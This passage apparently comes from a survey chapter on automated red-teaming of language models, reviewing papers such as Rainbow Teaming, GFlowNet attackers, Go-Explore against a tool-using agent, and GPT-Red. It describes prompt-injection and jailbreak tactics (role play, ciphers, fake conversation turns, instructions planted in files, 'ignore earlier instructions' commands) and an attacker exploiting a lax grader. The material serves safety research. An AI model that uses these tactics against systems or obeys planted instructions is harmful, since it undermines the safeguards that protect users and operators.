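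The table's success rates also overstate how often the attackers met their assigned goals, because they come from a general moderation model that accepted any sufficiently harmful reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked replies against the goals, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts, 3% for those trained on series, and zero for plain reinforcement learning. The attackers had largely learned to ignore their goals and elicit any reply the moderation model would accept.

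This problem disappeared in a second experiment, where the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material, such as web pages, that the target reads while doing another task. Training on series of attempts raised success from 2% to 42%, while overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. Supplying goals from outside preserved variety well when the attacker was rewarded only for meeting them.

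### Repairing the target between rounds

Yun and colleagues instead change the target during the search. Their program trains a GFlowNet attacker for a while, then fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far. Those attacks no longer earn a reward, so a fresh copy of the attacker has to find different ones. After several rounds, the program trains a final attacker on the successful prompts from every round. Fine-tuning the target added about 6% to the training time, and all the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison had the same number of queries to the grader.

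Yun and colleagues noticed that prompts could have a high embedding distance even when nearly all of them belonged to one category of harm, so they also measured how often two prompts fell into different categories, using the 11 categories of a safety model. If prompts are spread evenly over six categories, 5/6 of random pairs, or 83%, fall into different categories. If 95% of prompts are in one category and 5% in another, the figure is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. In their printed examples, the new method covers six categories, while each of the other trained attackers covers one. However, one of the six examples is an ordinary question about how to treat tetanus, and its listing as harmful specialized advice looks like a labelling error.

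Their most informative experiment resembles the repair test for failure classes. They fine-tuned separate copies of a target against each attacker's prompts, then attacked every copy with every method. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over four targets:

| Source of attacks | No repair | Repaired against plain reinforcement learning | Repaired against GFlowNet | Repaired against Active Attacks |
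|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot sampler | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| GFlowNet | 96.6% | 37.2% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Active Attacks | 88.8% | 55.0% | 28.1% | 0.4% |

Yun and colleagues emphasize the result for one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Active Attacks succeeded in 31.28% of attempts on the model repaired against the GFlowNet, while the GFlowNet succeeded in 0.07% of attempts on the model repaired against Active Attacks. They describe this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the ratio is almost meaningless because the denominator is so close to zero. The 31% is the useful figure because it measures how much the GFlowNet missed.

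In the few-shot row, about half of the untrained sampler's successes still worked after the target was repaired against plain reinforcement learning, which suggests that the sampler had found failures that reinforcement learning missed. Only about one in eleven still worked after a repair against Active Attacks. With 1,024 prompts per attacker, that is a drop from about 20 successes to two, which is too few to tell whether Active Attacks missed a class of failures or the target or grader was inconsistent.

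The paper gives nearly identical numbers for the few-shot sampler and for an attacker fine-tuned on existing harmful prompts, which may be an error. A target could also pass this test by learning to refuse almost everything, without each fault being repaired.

### A general-purpose attacker

Red-team models trained by reinforcement learning mostly learned to elicit harmful content that an existing grader could recognize. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) aimed to train a model that could pursue a new attack goal described in plain English, such as getting the target to write malware, without having trained on that goal.

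Most of the variety came from outside the attacker, Qwen3-8B, a model with ordinary safety training. For each goal, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote specific examples of the goal and ways of disguising a request. Combining these produced more than 36,000 training prompts, each giving the attacker something specific to aim for and a disguise to use. The larger model also wrote five yes-or-no questions per goal, which a judge model used to grade the target's replies. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack.

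The untrained attacker received the same kind of detailed prompts, which makes it a stronger baseline than in most of this research. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Attacker | Goals used in training | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Best trained version | 85% | 29.35% |

Padmakumar and colleagues chose the best version by its performance on the training goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. Training therefore helped in both cases, but much less on goals outside the training set. Neither version succeeded on some of the new goals, partly because the generated prompts no longer matched what the graders were checking.

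The comparison gives both attackers the same number of attempts at test time but doesn't count the attempts used in training. The best version made roughly half a million attacks during training, going through its prompts three times with five attacks per prompt. Extra attempts would also have helped the untrained attacker. If it had the same 20.87% chance of success on every prompt for a new goal, two tries per prompt would succeed at least once on 37.4% of them, about the same as the better trained version with one try. On the training goals, matching 85% would take five tries. The real number of tries would be higher because some prompts are much harder than others, but a developer interested in only a few new goals might do better to sample the untrained model repeatedly.

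Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity by the average embedding similarity between successful attacks on the same goal, and found that the untrained model's successes were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained versions. This result is more meaningful than the untrained attacker's high score in Beutel and colleagues' table because it counts only successes, but it doesn't show that the untrained model covered more failure classes. The trained attacker had two and a half times as many successes on the training goals, so it could have covered more classes even if its attacks were slightly more alike on average. Padmakumar and colleagues didn't sort successes by cause, so their results can't show whether either attacker found a class that the other missed.

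The loss of diversity was small compared with the collapse under plain reinforcement learning, probably because every prompt specified a different example and disguise. Among the trained versions, those with higher success rates also tended to have more diverse successes, so success and diversity did not simply trade off in this setup.

In an earlier pilot with less guidance, Padmakumar and colleagues trained the attacker on one goal at a time, using simple pattern-matching programs as graders. The attacks were less elaborate, and the attacker sometimes exploited the grader. For the malware goal, it learned to make a vague request for a script, because the grader checked only whether the reply contained code. They found no significant examples of such exploitation after they trained the attacker on many goals with the generated questions.

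They also tried adding a reward for diversity. The program first collected attacks from the untrained model, then rewarded the attacker for differing from them. In one setup, with a single pass through the training prompts, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on new ones, and the successful attacks were more diverse than the untrained model's. Another setup, with three passes and a different target and judge, had worked best without the diversity reward. When they added it, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

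Each result comes from a single run, and the setups differed in several ways, so the cause of the collapse is unknown. Padmakumar and colleagues weighted success and diversity equally and suggest that other settings might avoid the collapse. Even when training went well, the reward did not directly discourage repetition, because it compared each attack with the untrained model's attacks, not with the attacker's own earlier ones. When the researchers read the attacks from the diversity-trained model, they could not identify any new features, despite the better diversity score.

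### Learned and random combinations of tactics

Choosing an attacker model's instructions at random can also compete with learning which ones to choose. WildTeaming (2024) randomly picks a harmful request and a disguise tactic from large human-written collections, and has a language model combine them into an attack. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) kept the collections and the attacker model but had a small neural network learn which combinations to try.

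At each step, the program draws 500 random combinations. For each one, the network predicts the chance of success and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score from a bell curve centered on the prediction, with a width set by the uncertainty, and tries the combination with the highest score. If one combination has a predicted success rate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the second still gets the higher score about a quarter of the time. The program therefore keeps testing options whose chances of success are still uncertain. This approach is called a contextual bandit.

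Each method had 10,000 attempts. Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious version of the bandit that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. Against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the successful attacks were as follows:

| Choice of combination | Successes | Different requests | Different tactics | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
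| Learned, cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Learned, aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

This is a fairer test of randomness than most, because every method used the same attacker, material and number of attempts. The random method rarely repeated itself, but so many of its attempts failed that both learned versions succeeded with more distinct requests and more tactics. The cautious version's attacks were not noticeably more alike than the random method's. The aggressive version had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one but used fewer distinct requests, so its extra successes came largely from attacking the same subjects in different ways.

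Tactics in this count differ in their text but may belong to the same failure class. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the cautious version's successful tactics by embedding, they found nine families, including role-playing and fictional framing. They did not group the random method's 876 successes this way, so those could include a family that the bandit neglected.

They also compared the aggressive version with other red-teaming methods on HarmBench, a public set of harmful behaviours. It drew out all of the behaviours from one target and 93.4% from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But a behaviour counted as a success if any of up to 150 attempts worked, so an attacker that succeeded in 2% of independent attempts at every behaviour would score 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%.

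## Red teaming with archives of varied attacks

The bandit at the end of the previous section could ignore combinations of request and tactic that rarely worked. An archive can force a search to attempt every combination by giving each one a place to fill. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models in this way. Its attacker was Llama 2 70B, an ordinary chat model that rewrote prompts on request and needed no special training.

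### How Rainbow Teaming fills its grid

The grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program starts with some prompts written from scratch and then repeats these steps 2,000 times, working on a batch of prompts each time:

1. It picks a stored prompt at random.
2. It picks a different cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. The chance of picking a cell falls exponentially as its score rises. At the setting used, a cell that scores 0.5 is about 150 times as likely to come up as one that scores 1.
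3. The attacker rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
4. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original, which happens to about 24% of rewrites.
5. The target answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, several times and in both orders, and the prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

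The original MAP-Elites measures each new solution to decide which cell of the archive it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and tells the attacker to write a prompt that fits it. This keeps the attacker from neglecting whole categories, but no step checks that the new prompt has the subject and style of its cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's comparisons with scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Llama Guard then rated more of the stored prompts as successful, but GPT-4 rated fewer as successful, so the search had partly exploited Llama Guard.

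With the standard method, GPT-4 counted about 92% of the stored prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the 100 prompts the program kept. The paper gives batch sizes of 16 and 32 for these experiments, so the program wrote between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates to get them. The rates for trained attackers in the previous section mostly cover every attempt, which is a much harder test.

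### What the archive contributes

Two control experiments changed only how the attacker produced new prompts. In one, it wrote each prompt from scratch instead of rewriting a stored one. In the other, it rewrote stored prompts but never moved them to a different cell of the archive. Both had lower success rates than the full method against Llama 2-chat 7B.

The first control is the better test of the archive, because the grid, the models and the judge stayed the same. The paper only plots its results for harmful prompts, but it gives figures for a similar search for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong:

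| | Rewriting stored questions | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 97% | 90% |
| Average score | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Word overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The attacker filled 90% of the cells without using any stored question. Most of the coverage therefore came from a list of cells to work through and a model that could follow it. Stored questions added less coverage and helped most with short questions, which the attacker seldom wrote from scratch. Some filled cells contain only a failed question, because the program keeps one in an otherwise empty cell and gives it a score of 0.1.

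Neither control shows how well the same attacker would do without a grid. A comparison with PAIR, which refines prompts for one harmful behaviour at a time, comes closer to showing this. With the same attacker model, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of 100 specified behaviours and PAIR elicited 11, as judged by Llama Guard. With a stricter classifier, the counts were seven and one. PAIR wrote 2,000 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 were those kept from what was probably a much longer search, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

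### Several specialized attackers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined a grid with reinforcement learning. They trained four small attackers based on GPT-2 and divided 11 attack styles among them. Each attacker had to use its styles on all 14 risk categories, for a total of 154 cells. At each training step, an attacker receives a cell to aim for and earns:

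reward = P(right category) × P(right style) × P(harmful answer)

Judge models estimate the three probabilities. An attack with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.36. If the estimated chance that it has the requested style is 5% instead of 50%, it scores only 0.036, even if the answer is just as harmful. Every 400 steps, the program tests the attackers and reassigns the styles, giving each attacker in turn the remaining style that it produces most often. An archive that can hold many prompts per cell supplies past attacks for further training.

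The table shows the share of cells each method filled. The last three methods used the same number of evaluations, and their figures are averages over five runs.

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates example attacks | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Imitates examples, told which cell to aim for | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
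| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Four specialized attackers | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Further training the imitating attacker with plain reinforcement learning lowered its coverage on all three targets, so here too the less trained searcher reached more kinds of attack. Giving the imitating attacker a specific cell to aim for raised its coverage to at least the GFlowNet's level, without any reinforcement learning.

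The results do not show how much specialization adds, because the comparison does not include a lone attacker trained to hit assigned cells. The number of attackers seems to matter little for coverage. On Gemma-2-9B, two attackers filled 96% of the cells and eight filled 98%. In tests on smaller targets, several attackers without assigned cells did cover more cells than a single GFlowNet attacker, but the paper plots those results without giving the numbers.

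A cell also counts as filled if the prompt in it barely works, so 98% coverage does not mean that 98% of the cells held a reliable attack. On Gemma-2-9B, the specialized attackers' harmfulness scores added up to 93.9 over about 151 cells, an average of 0.62. Plain reinforcement learning had a lower total but a higher average, 0.72 over about 89 cells.

Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% to 66% of the cells in this comparison. It started from poorer examples, and Wang and colleagues used judge models to assign each prompt to a cell, so a prompt written for one style could be placed under another. To check that their results did not depend on one judge, they used a different model to relabel the attack styles. The specialized attackers' total scores fell by 2% to 10%, but they still did best on every target. This is a good check on the labels, but it doesn't show whether the 11 styles correspond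 to different weaknesses.

### Readable strategies

A grid of prompts can be hard to interpret, since a long prompt may combine several tricks. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolved short descriptions of attacks instead of prompts. Each description names one of six strategies, such as role play or a hypothetical framing, and one of six encodings, such as a simple cipher or plain text. It can also include a second strategy and a persona. Templates turn the description into a prompt, so every mutation produces a well-formed attack that a developer can easily classify.

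The search found different weaknesses in different models. GPT-4o-mini complied with requests framed as hypotheticals and written in a cipher, but refused direct requests and role play. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with direct requests written in a cipher, but refused requests that made false claims of authority.

This readability comes from using a fixed list of strategies, so the search can never find one that isn't on the list. It is also unclear whether the search needs evolution. Each run against these two models made up to 900 attempts, enough to try all 36 pairs of strategy and encoding 25 times each, and Mitra does not compare the method with simply trying every pair. The grid also had six ranges of prompt length, which made 216 cells, and the search filled 36 of them. It had almost stopped filling new cells by the 20th of its 30 generations.

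The grader looked for refusal phrases and misjudged about 12% of a sample of 50 answers. Every attack carried the same vague placeholder request, so a success shows that the model complied with the framing, not that it would provide dangerous information. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy peaked at the same ambiguous score of 0.4, so evolution had nothing to improve on.

### Species without a preset grid

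Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, let the categories form during the search. Their program groups similar prompts into species and usually breeds new prompts within one species or across several. It does not breed from a species that has stopped improving.

They compared two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. They also compared two ways of grouping prompts into species. The first puts a prompt in a species if it is similar enough to that species' best member. The second links similar prompts into chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three can share a species even when A doesn't resemble C.

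Each version had ten runs of 2,000 attempts against Llama 3.1-8B, starting from the same 50 prompts. A moderation model scored the answers from 0 to 1:

| Similarity | Grouping | Median number of species | Median score of best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | none | 0.60 |
| Embedding | Best member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Best member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
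| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |

The version with the fewest species was tied for the highest score, even though one species typically held over 99% of its grouped prompts. The confidence intervals for the difference between chains and best members include zero under both similarity measures, so the scores do not show which grouping is better. The best 50 prompts became more alike over time in every version.

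The embedding and implication versions both scored 0.80, but the high-scoring prompts from the embedding version covered more topics. It found 21 species whose best prompts scored above 0.9, and these covered 20 topics. The implication version found 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with a single starting prompt.

Forming species removes the need to list categories in advance, but the choice of similarity measure then shapes the groups much as a list of categories would. On a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, chains based on embeddings put 1.7% of grouped prompts in a species about another topic, while chains based on implication misplaced 81%. Even embeddings group prompts by their text rather than by why the target failed.

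### Teams of searchers against a tool-using agent

Attacks on an agent that reads files, sends email and runs commands may work only after several steps. Go-Explore, an algorithm first applied to games, suits such problems because it keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to test an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers planted malicious instructions in files and looked for cases where the agent obeyed them. Between 70% and 90% of their detector's alerts were false. They counted an attack as verified only if a dangerous operation immediately followed the planted text and succeeded.

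A single searcher had 180 seconds, and a team of three had the same total between them. The enhanced searcher had several additions, including extra rewards and prompts aimed at particular operations. The mixed team had one simple member, one with targeted prompts and one with extra rewards.

| Searchers | Alerts | Verified attacks | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enhanced | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| One simple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
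| Three identical simple | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Three different | 16 | 2 | 2 |

Both of the mixed team's attacks came from its simple member, which had only 60 seconds. In the team of identical members, one raised all seven alerts and the other two raised none. So neither team's second type of attack came from combining different searchers, although Bhatt and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between the number of attacks and their diversity.

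Repetition is a simpler explanation. As with the Qbert bug, repeating an unreliable search makes it more likely to succeed at least once. If a simple run finds attacks one time in three, a team of three finds something about 70% of the time. The identical team's members had the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, yet their results differed, which is possible because GPT-4o-mini's answers also vary. Another simple run supports this explanation. In 150 seconds, with a filter against suspicious text switched on, it found six attacks of three types, more than any searcher or team in the table.

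All four rows of the table come from seed 42, which turned out to be unusual. In a separate experiment, Bhatt and colleagues counted alerts for five seeds, using two rules for deciding when situations were the same. One rule compared only the names of the tools used, and the other compared the full details:

| Seed | Tool names only | Full details |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
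| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |

The factor of eight is the ratio between the two rules on seed 42, though the paper describes it as the spread between seeds. Across seeds, the detailed rule gave between 0 and 16 alerts. Without seed 42, both rules average 1.75 alerts. Another experiment also includes a run with the detailed rule and seed 42, and none of that run's 16 alerts was a verified attack. With this much variation, one run per method cannot show that a team finds more types than an enhanced searcher.

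A larger test used up to 100 searchers, each with a different seed and 60 seconds to run. The number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 searchers, while the number of attacks kept rising, to 54 with 100. This is better evidence because it pools many runs, and it suggests that extra copies of one kind of searcher soon repeat known types. It cannot show whether a different kind of searcher would have found more types.

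The plateau may also be due more to the detector than to the agent. The detector classified attacks by what the agent did, such as writing a file or running a command, so two different weaknesses that both led to a written file would count as one type. The paper names only five types, and four is nearly all of them. With the filter on, even 100 searchers found only one type. Bhatt and colleagues say the filter blocked the others, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier filtered run, which found three.

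### What a full grid can hide

An archive rewards variety only along the dimensions its designers chose. As in the football search, one weakness can fill several cells, and two weaknesses can compete for the same cell. For example, if a model complies with any request framed as role play, that weakness alone can fill ten cells of Rainbow Teaming's grid.

Rainbow Teaming uses a similarity filter to stop one effective prompt from filling many cells. Without the filter, the share of stored prompts that succeeded rose from 92% to 99%, but word overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79 as effective prompts spread to several cells with little change. A grid alone therefore does not guarantee variety. The filter solves only part of the problem, because it compares the wording of a new prompt, and only with the prompt it came from.

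An experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the cells overlap. They filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, then trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts in 12 of them. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three grids fell from 92% to 0.3%, so those prompts had exposed almost nothing that the first 1,200 had not. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. The 15 nearly full grids had therefore missed some of the model's weaknesses, or at least some ways of exploiting them.

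One response is to choose categories that don't overlap. *AutoPI* (2026), which makes coverage an explicit goal in attacks on agents, criticizes earlier lists of techniques for having overlapping categories. Without overlap, one attack can't count more than once, though one weakness may still produce attacks in several categories.

Another response is to count only confirmed vulnerabilities, so that failed attacks don't raise the diversity score. *ASPIRE* (2026) classifies these vulnerabilities separately by consequence, attack method and where the malicious text was planted. An attacker that finds many methods with the same consequence will score well for variety of method but badly for variety of consequence. People still choose the categories, but separate scores show which kind of variety the search achieved.

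A third approach measures what each attack adds, without using categories. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes union coverage, the share of test prompts on which at least one variant of an attack works. If two variants each work on 40% of prompts, their union coverage is 40% if they succeed on the same prompts and 80% if they succeed on entirely different ones. This measures the overlap between attacks directly, but it does not count failure classes, since two variants may exploit the same weakness on different prompts.

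### How much a covered grid can guarantee

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) applied MAP-Elites to graders that score each step of a mathematical solution. An edit counted as an exploit if it made a correct solution wrong and raised its score. They distinguished the cells where the search had tried an edit from those where it had found an exploit, a distinction missing from many coverage figures.

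They also proved that the share of cells repaired puts no useful limit on the worst remaining exploit, because a single unrepaired cell may contain the worst one. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, repairing 96% of them left an exploit 62% as severe as the original worst. The average is easier to control. Each repaired cell had a remaining severity of 0.017, so the average over all cells was at most 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04.

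A guarantee about the worst case needs more information. Suppose every possible attack lies within a distance r of one that the developer has tested, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every tested attack now has severity at most ε. Then no attack has severity above ε + Lr. Nobody has a reliable way to measure r or L for attacks written in ordinary language, and neither can be calculated from the number of filled cells.

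With a real grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 exploits that padded a wrong solution with plausible extra steps. Padding works when the grader averages its scores. If k steps have an average score of r̄ and the attacker adds m steps with an average of ū, the overall average changes by:

m(ū − r̄)/(k + m)

For example, adding four steps that score 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.75. If the grader uses the lowest score instead, extra steps can't raise the result. Under that rule, the search found one exploit instead of 44, so nearly all of the 44 belonged to a single failure class.

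Shihab and Afrin also retrained the grader on exploits from the archive, which cut the exploit rate from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. They attribute the improvement to training on adversarial examples, not to the diversity of the archive.

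## What a more capable attacker gains

Most of the archive experiments kept the attacker model fixed and changed how it searched. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) instead varied the models, using the same four search methods in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target.

### Stronger attackers, stronger targets

The attackers were 22 models with downloadable weights, from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families. The 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to elicit 50 harmful behaviours taken from the HarmBench benchmark. It wrote an attack, received the target's reply and a judge's feedback, and tried again. A behaviour counted as elicited if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

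Ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks, so a plain comparison would have measured willingness as well as ability. Panfilov and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed most of its refusals. They then measured each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rose almost linearly with its exam score. The paper gives the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. The correlation was strongest for the exam's questions on social sciences, such as psychology, and weaker for those on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion, though they note that a correlation can't establish this.

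The target's ability matters as well. Let a be the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both as fractions. The capability gap is:

δ = log[a/(1 − a)] − log[t/(1 − t)]

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted the success rate s with:

log[s/(1 − s)] = kδ + b

This gives a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in which success stays high while the attacker is well ahead and falls quickly as the target overtakes it. The median values, leaving out a few early Llama models, were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the best one in the study, should succeed on 68% of behaviours against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target at its own level, and 5% against one that scores 85%.

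The early Llama models resisted attack far better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of their safety training. The curve therefore reflects how developers happened to train most models up to 2025. Against those models, a weaker attacker does worse on average and faces more targets that it can't break.

### What the best rate leaves out

The result for each pair is the highest success rate that any of the four methods achieved. These rates don't measure how much the behaviours elicited by different attackers overlap. If a strong attacker elicits 30 of the 50 behaviours from a target and a weak one elicits 10, running both could elicit anywhere from 30 to 40.

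Panfilov and colleagues fitted their curves to the rates, not to lists of which behaviours each attacker elicited, so the curves can't show whether weak attackers succeeded where strong ones failed.

Taking the best of four methods also hides how they complement each other. PAIR and TAP, a branching version of PAIR, did better overall. Crescendo, which steers the target over several turns, and PAP, which uses persuasion techniques, did better against the more robust targets. A developer who chose the method with the best average would have had a weaker one against those targets.

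The judge's ability mattered less than the attacker's. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the same attacker but changed the judge, the model that gave it feedback, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts worked hardly changed. Better judges only helped to pick the best attempt. A developer who can check all the attempts afterwards can therefore use a cheaper judge and spend the savings on the attacker.

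### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The attackers in that study had no special training in attack, apart from losing their refusals. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe what happens when a developer starts with a much stronger model and trains it heavily. OpenAI began with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, specializes in prompt injections. Its training repeats these steps:

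1. The program picks a task, a defender model to carry it out, a harmful goal such as leaking private data, and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text.
2. The attacker drafts attacks and tests them on the defender, sees how the defender responds, and submits a final version.
3. The program checks that the attack follows the rules, and gives no reward if it doesn't.
4. The program plants the attack and lets the defender continue with its task.
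5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Both models then learn from the result.

The testing in step 2 is valuable by itself. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that received no training succeeded more often when each attempt built on the ones before than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The gap grew with the number of attempts. An attacker that learns from failure this well can gain more from extra attempts than the coverage formula predicts.

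### Humans, an untrained model and ten tasks

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the model with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training.

Part of this gap comes from testing attacks on the defender. Wallace and colleagues found that the original GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better once it could test its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still.

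The comparison also fixed the goal and setting of each attack in advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Panfilov and colleagues list tricks that people discovered and automated methods did not naturally produce, such as putting a request in the past tense. They also note that automated methods with access to a model's internals can find effective inputs that look like nonsense, which people often miss.

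When Wallace and colleagues later replayed the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained using GPT-Red's attacks, none worked. This doesn't establish that the humans had found nothing extra, because they wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red could still break the model in just under 4% of attempts on the same kind of scenario. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, too, old attacks stopped working after retraining, but a fresh search found new ones. Finding out what humans would add would require a fresh attempt by them on GPT-5.6.

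Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 is more useful for judging ability, since one was developed from the other. Wallace and colleagues had both attack a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks. Each attacker had three separate runs, and could choose which task to try next and use what it learned on one task in others. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

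One would expect this pattern if the hard tasks resembled the deep class in the worked example at the start, which the weak searcher could never hit. The evidence is thin, with ten tasks and three runs, and the test counted broken tasks rather than kinds of attack. Still, the result is a practical reason to pay for training, and also to use the untrained model first and save the more expensive trained one for the tasks it fails to break.

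Some of trained attackers' successes result from the grader's faults rather than the defender's. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender was told not to use special symbols, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues say that attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules like this one. Such a success would be useful to someone testing the grader, but it inflates the success rate against the defender.

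### Variety from many defenders

In preliminary GPT-Red training runs with a single defender, the attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks, much as earlier red-team models had. Training the attacker against a fixed defender improved it mainly against that defender, made it worse against others, and made it more likely to settle on one strategy.

Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different types of attack, gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's particular weaknesses. An invented example shows how this can work. Four types of attack succeed at these rates against three defenders:

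| Type of attack | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Aimed at A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Aimed at B | 0% | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| Aimed at C | 0% | 0% | 90% | 30% |

An attacker that trains only against A does best with the attack type aimed at A. If it faces all three defenders but can't tell which one it is attacking, the general type succeeds most often. If it can test a few attacks first and recognize its opponent, it can succeed 90% of the time, but only by keeping three types in use. Variety therefore depends on the attacker's ability to probe as well as on the mix of defenders. If the general type worked 95% of the time against every defender, the attacker would have no reason to keep the others, so variety also requires defenders that resist different attacks.

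A test by Wallace and colleagues fits this account. They trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders that did not learn during the run, then took the attacks that worked against each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the attacker had found strategies specific to each model.

An attack that beats a weak defender may fail against a strong one simply because the strong one resists more attacks of every kind. Attacks are specialized when those that beat defender A fail against defender B and those that beat B fail against A. Even then, two attacks may exploit the same weakness with details adjusted to each model, so the number of failed transfers does not measure the number of failure classes.

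When the defenders learn, variety can also come from change over time. In a run with a learning defender, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker switched to another. Early on, the attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later produced text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, which worked against a wide range of models. Another research group independently discovered the same type of attack at around the same time, so even this one was within reach of other searchers.

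Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker did not seem to lose old skills as it learned new ones. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity in the final GPT-Red's attacks, even among repeated attempts in the same setting. They judged this by reading attacks rather than counting classes of attack, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the many defenders prevented.

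### When a restriction helps

A general attacker can neglect a technique it is able to use. *AutoPI* gives an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). With 150 attempts per scenario, a general adaptive attacker failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only one technique, disguising its text as a new turn in the conversation, it failed in 36%.

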